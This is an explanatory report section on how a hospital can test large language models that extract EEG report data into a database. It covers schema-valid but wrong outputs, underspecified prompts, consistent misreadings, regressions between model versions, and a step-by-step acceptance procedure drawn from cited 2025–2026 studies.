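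In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured the gap between valid and correct output using 300 invented restaurant orders and a seven-item menu. With a required schema, every output from four open models had the right form, but the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right, and the weakest, Gemma 2 2B, got 2.0%. In 41.7% of all cases, Gemma accepted an order it should have refused or queried, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Requiring the schema reduced these dangerous acceptances in the two smallest models but made little difference to how many orders were right. The test was small and artificial, and the scoring was strict, since leaving out a default size counted as an error.

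*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports the same problem in harder material. Annotators checked 100 outputs and changed 272 of the 858 values, even though every output fitted its schema.

The hospital can write further rules for a program to check. For example, if "seizure_seen" is false, the count must be 0, and no seizure can last longer than the recording. Where safety is at stake, Li advises blocking an output that fails such a check and asking for clarification instead of letting software repair it. These rules catch contradictions but not errors that leave the record consistent.

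### Test behaviour when the training data are unknown

The hospital can still write down the task, the patients and the cost of each error, as it did for the detector. But it mostly has to give up comparing its data statistically with the training data, because that requires a sample or at least a numerical summary of the training inputs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers on what they disclose, lists training data among the subjects they are most opaque about. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and this duty began to apply in stages in August 2025 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). However, a hospital can't compute a statistical distance from a written summary, and in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for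 Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) accuse big developers of avoiding even this duty.

The comparison might not help much even if the hospital had the data. Suppose a model learned from ten trillion words, and one in a million, or ten million words, came from EEG reports. That is plenty, but a classifier would hardly ever confuse the hospital's reports with random training text, so the divergence D would be close to its maximum of 2. The hospital would learn almost nothing from this enormous shift about whether the model could read its reports.

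The hospital therefore has to rely mostly on behavioural tests. It could take 300 of its own reports, have neurologists fill in the correct entries, and score the model against them. It should sample patients and calculate intervals as it would for a detector. It should also run each report several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Private reports are better test material than public tests, whose questions and answers may have been in the training data. Developers often don't report whether they were, either.

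### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt, which *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a "behavioural specification", specifies only part of a model's behaviour. For example, "Record how many seizures the report describes" doesn't specify whether an eight-second discharge counts as a seizure, or what to enter if the summary contradicts the detailed findings. How the model handles these cases depends on its training.

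Yang and colleagues measured how often such prompts, which they call underspecified, produce what a developer would want. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. A short program or a second language model then checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The hospital's most important requirements are probably conditional too. For example, if a technician stopped the recording early, the database shouldn't list the patient as having had no seizures.

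Stating every requirement in the prompt can also make a model follow them less reliably. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 stated together, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better. Yang and colleagues suggest stating only the requirements that a model doesn't already meet, while still testing all of them. When they used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state for a Llama model, accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter.

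Some developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. These only partly supply the missing specification, because they are written in prose and a program can check only parts of them. For example, a program can test whether an answer is in the user's language, but not whether it shows good judgement. Another language model can act as a judge, and the judges that Yang and colleagues used agreed with people 95.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a requirement that a model breaks in a third of its answers, but not one that it breaks in one answer out of a hundred, because the judge's own errors would outnumber the real failures.

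### Ten identical answers to an unclear request

One way to look for gaps in a prompt is to run it repeatedly. If the model counts an eight-second discharge as a seizure in some runs but not in others, the prompt needs a rule for such cases. A prompt can still be unclear when all the answers agree.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the idea on short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, using versions whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every task. All ten programs gave matching outputs on every test input for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. With 25 programs per task, the range was still 23.8% to 61.6%.

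Sometimes the programs all did what the task's author had meant. But for 23% to 55% of the unclear tasks, they all behaved the same way and were wrong, compared with about one in ten of the original tasks. One original task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer in the author's tests was the largest whole number.

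More samples help slowly. If k samples all agree, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the chance of some other behaviour is below

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

That is 26% for ten samples and 11% for 25. Getting below 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even unlimited samples would only show how the model tends to respond, so they can't establish that the request had one reading.

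The failure also affects tools that ask the user a question whenever the samples disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such a tool gave a wrong program without asking a question for 23% to 50% of the unclear MBPP tasks. The flaws were artificial and the exercises short, so the rates may differ for EEG reports. The hospital can get a better check by having two neurologists fill in the entries for some difficult reports, using only the prompt as their guide. Each disagreement between them may reveal a missing rule.

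### A better average can hide new failures

A hospital will have to change models even if it is satisfied with its current one. *AI Assurance* reports that providers retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of their general release. The replacement usually has a higher average score, but it may do worse on some tasks.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models 900 public test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

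| New version | Test | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

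Even where the average score rose, results on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes fail, so an easier workload would probably show fewer changes. They found that the 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points under looser scoring that forgives small formatting differences. A doctor reading the output might never notice those differences, but they could cause a database program to reject it.

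Results for a subgroup can move in the opposite direction from the average. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the knowledge score rose but accuracy on medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. Medical accuracy then rose to 74.4% in GPT-5.6 Sol. There were only 57 medical questions, so this is weak evidence about medicine in general, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to look at results for its own subgroups.

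The prompt affects how much an update breaks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that grade how well documents answer a search. With one prompt, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made only 2.3% of cases worse, but with another prompt, updates made a much larger share worse in nearly every model family. Updates are especially likely to break requirements that the prompt omits. In the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, a quality that earlier users might have taken for granted.

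*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts, across models, which cases an update will break, so the hospital still has to run its tests.

### How to accept a new version

The same procedure works for a new version and for a different supplier's model.

1. Write down every requirement, including those the current model meets without being told, and turn each into test cases. The hospital would include reports with eight-second discharges, contradictory reports, reports that never mention seizures and a few documents that aren't EEG reports at all.
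2. Run the old and new models on every case several times, with the same prompt and settings.
3. List the cases that got worse, and compare the results by patient age, ward and length of report.
4. Revise the prompt where the new model fails, then run the whole set again, since a repair for one requirement can break another.
5. Once the new model passes, make the program request that exact version, and store the version's name with every database entry.
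6. Repeat all this whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Step 2 needs several runs because a single run misses many of the cases that got worse. If the old model gets a report right 95% of the time and the new one 60%, running each model once will show the old one right and the new one wrong only 38% of the time (0.95 × 0.4). In Xu and Wu's data, single runs showed this change for 87 of the 202 cases that had reliably got worse.

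The hospital should decide beforehand which failures it will tolerate. It might accept a few more entries of "not stated" but no increase in missed seizures. *AI Assurance* recommends retesting every prompt if the software calls the model several times for each report, for example once to find the seizures and once to format the entry. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar cycle of testing and revision at the company Tursio. The first change of model there took a couple of months, and the structured procedure cut this to a couple of weeks. Fixing the model version prevents an unannounced switch to a newer one, but only until the supplier retires the fixed version.

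### Whether broad training makes matching unnecessary

A mismatch between the training data and the job is probably less of a problem for a large language model than for a detector trained on adults at one hospital. The language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, and a user can explain an unfamiliar job in the prompt. On the web pages in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the required schema in 98.8% and 98.3% of cases, compared with 91.9% for the researchers' own model. They were also better at producing the right field names. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a general model just because its developer never set out to collect EEG reports.

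But accuracy still varies widely with the material. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts into JSON. The best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings. The researchers had converted everything to text first, so the models' ability to see or hear can't explain the differences. They attribute the low score on meetings to the length of the transcripts. The scoring was harsh, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. Newer models would probably score higher. Even so, a hospital that had seen only the encyclopedia score would have greatly overestimated how well the same models handle long transcripts.

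Accuracy can also differ between jobs that look almost the same. In Li's restaurant test, GPT-OSS 120B correctly handled 93% of the orders that conflicted with an allergy, but only 37% of those that conflicted with a diet, such as a vegan asking for a burger with cheese. Both sets of orders used the same menu, schema and prompt, but each set had only 30 orders.

None of these studies compares a general model with a specialist one on clinical reports, so the hospital can't use them to decide which to buy. But they do show that it can't safely assume a high general score will hold for its reports. Broad training also can't teach a model local conventions, such as whether a ward counts eight-second discharges as seizures. The hospital can state its rule in one sentence of the prompt, which is far easier than retraining a detector, but it then needs to test whether the model follows the rule.
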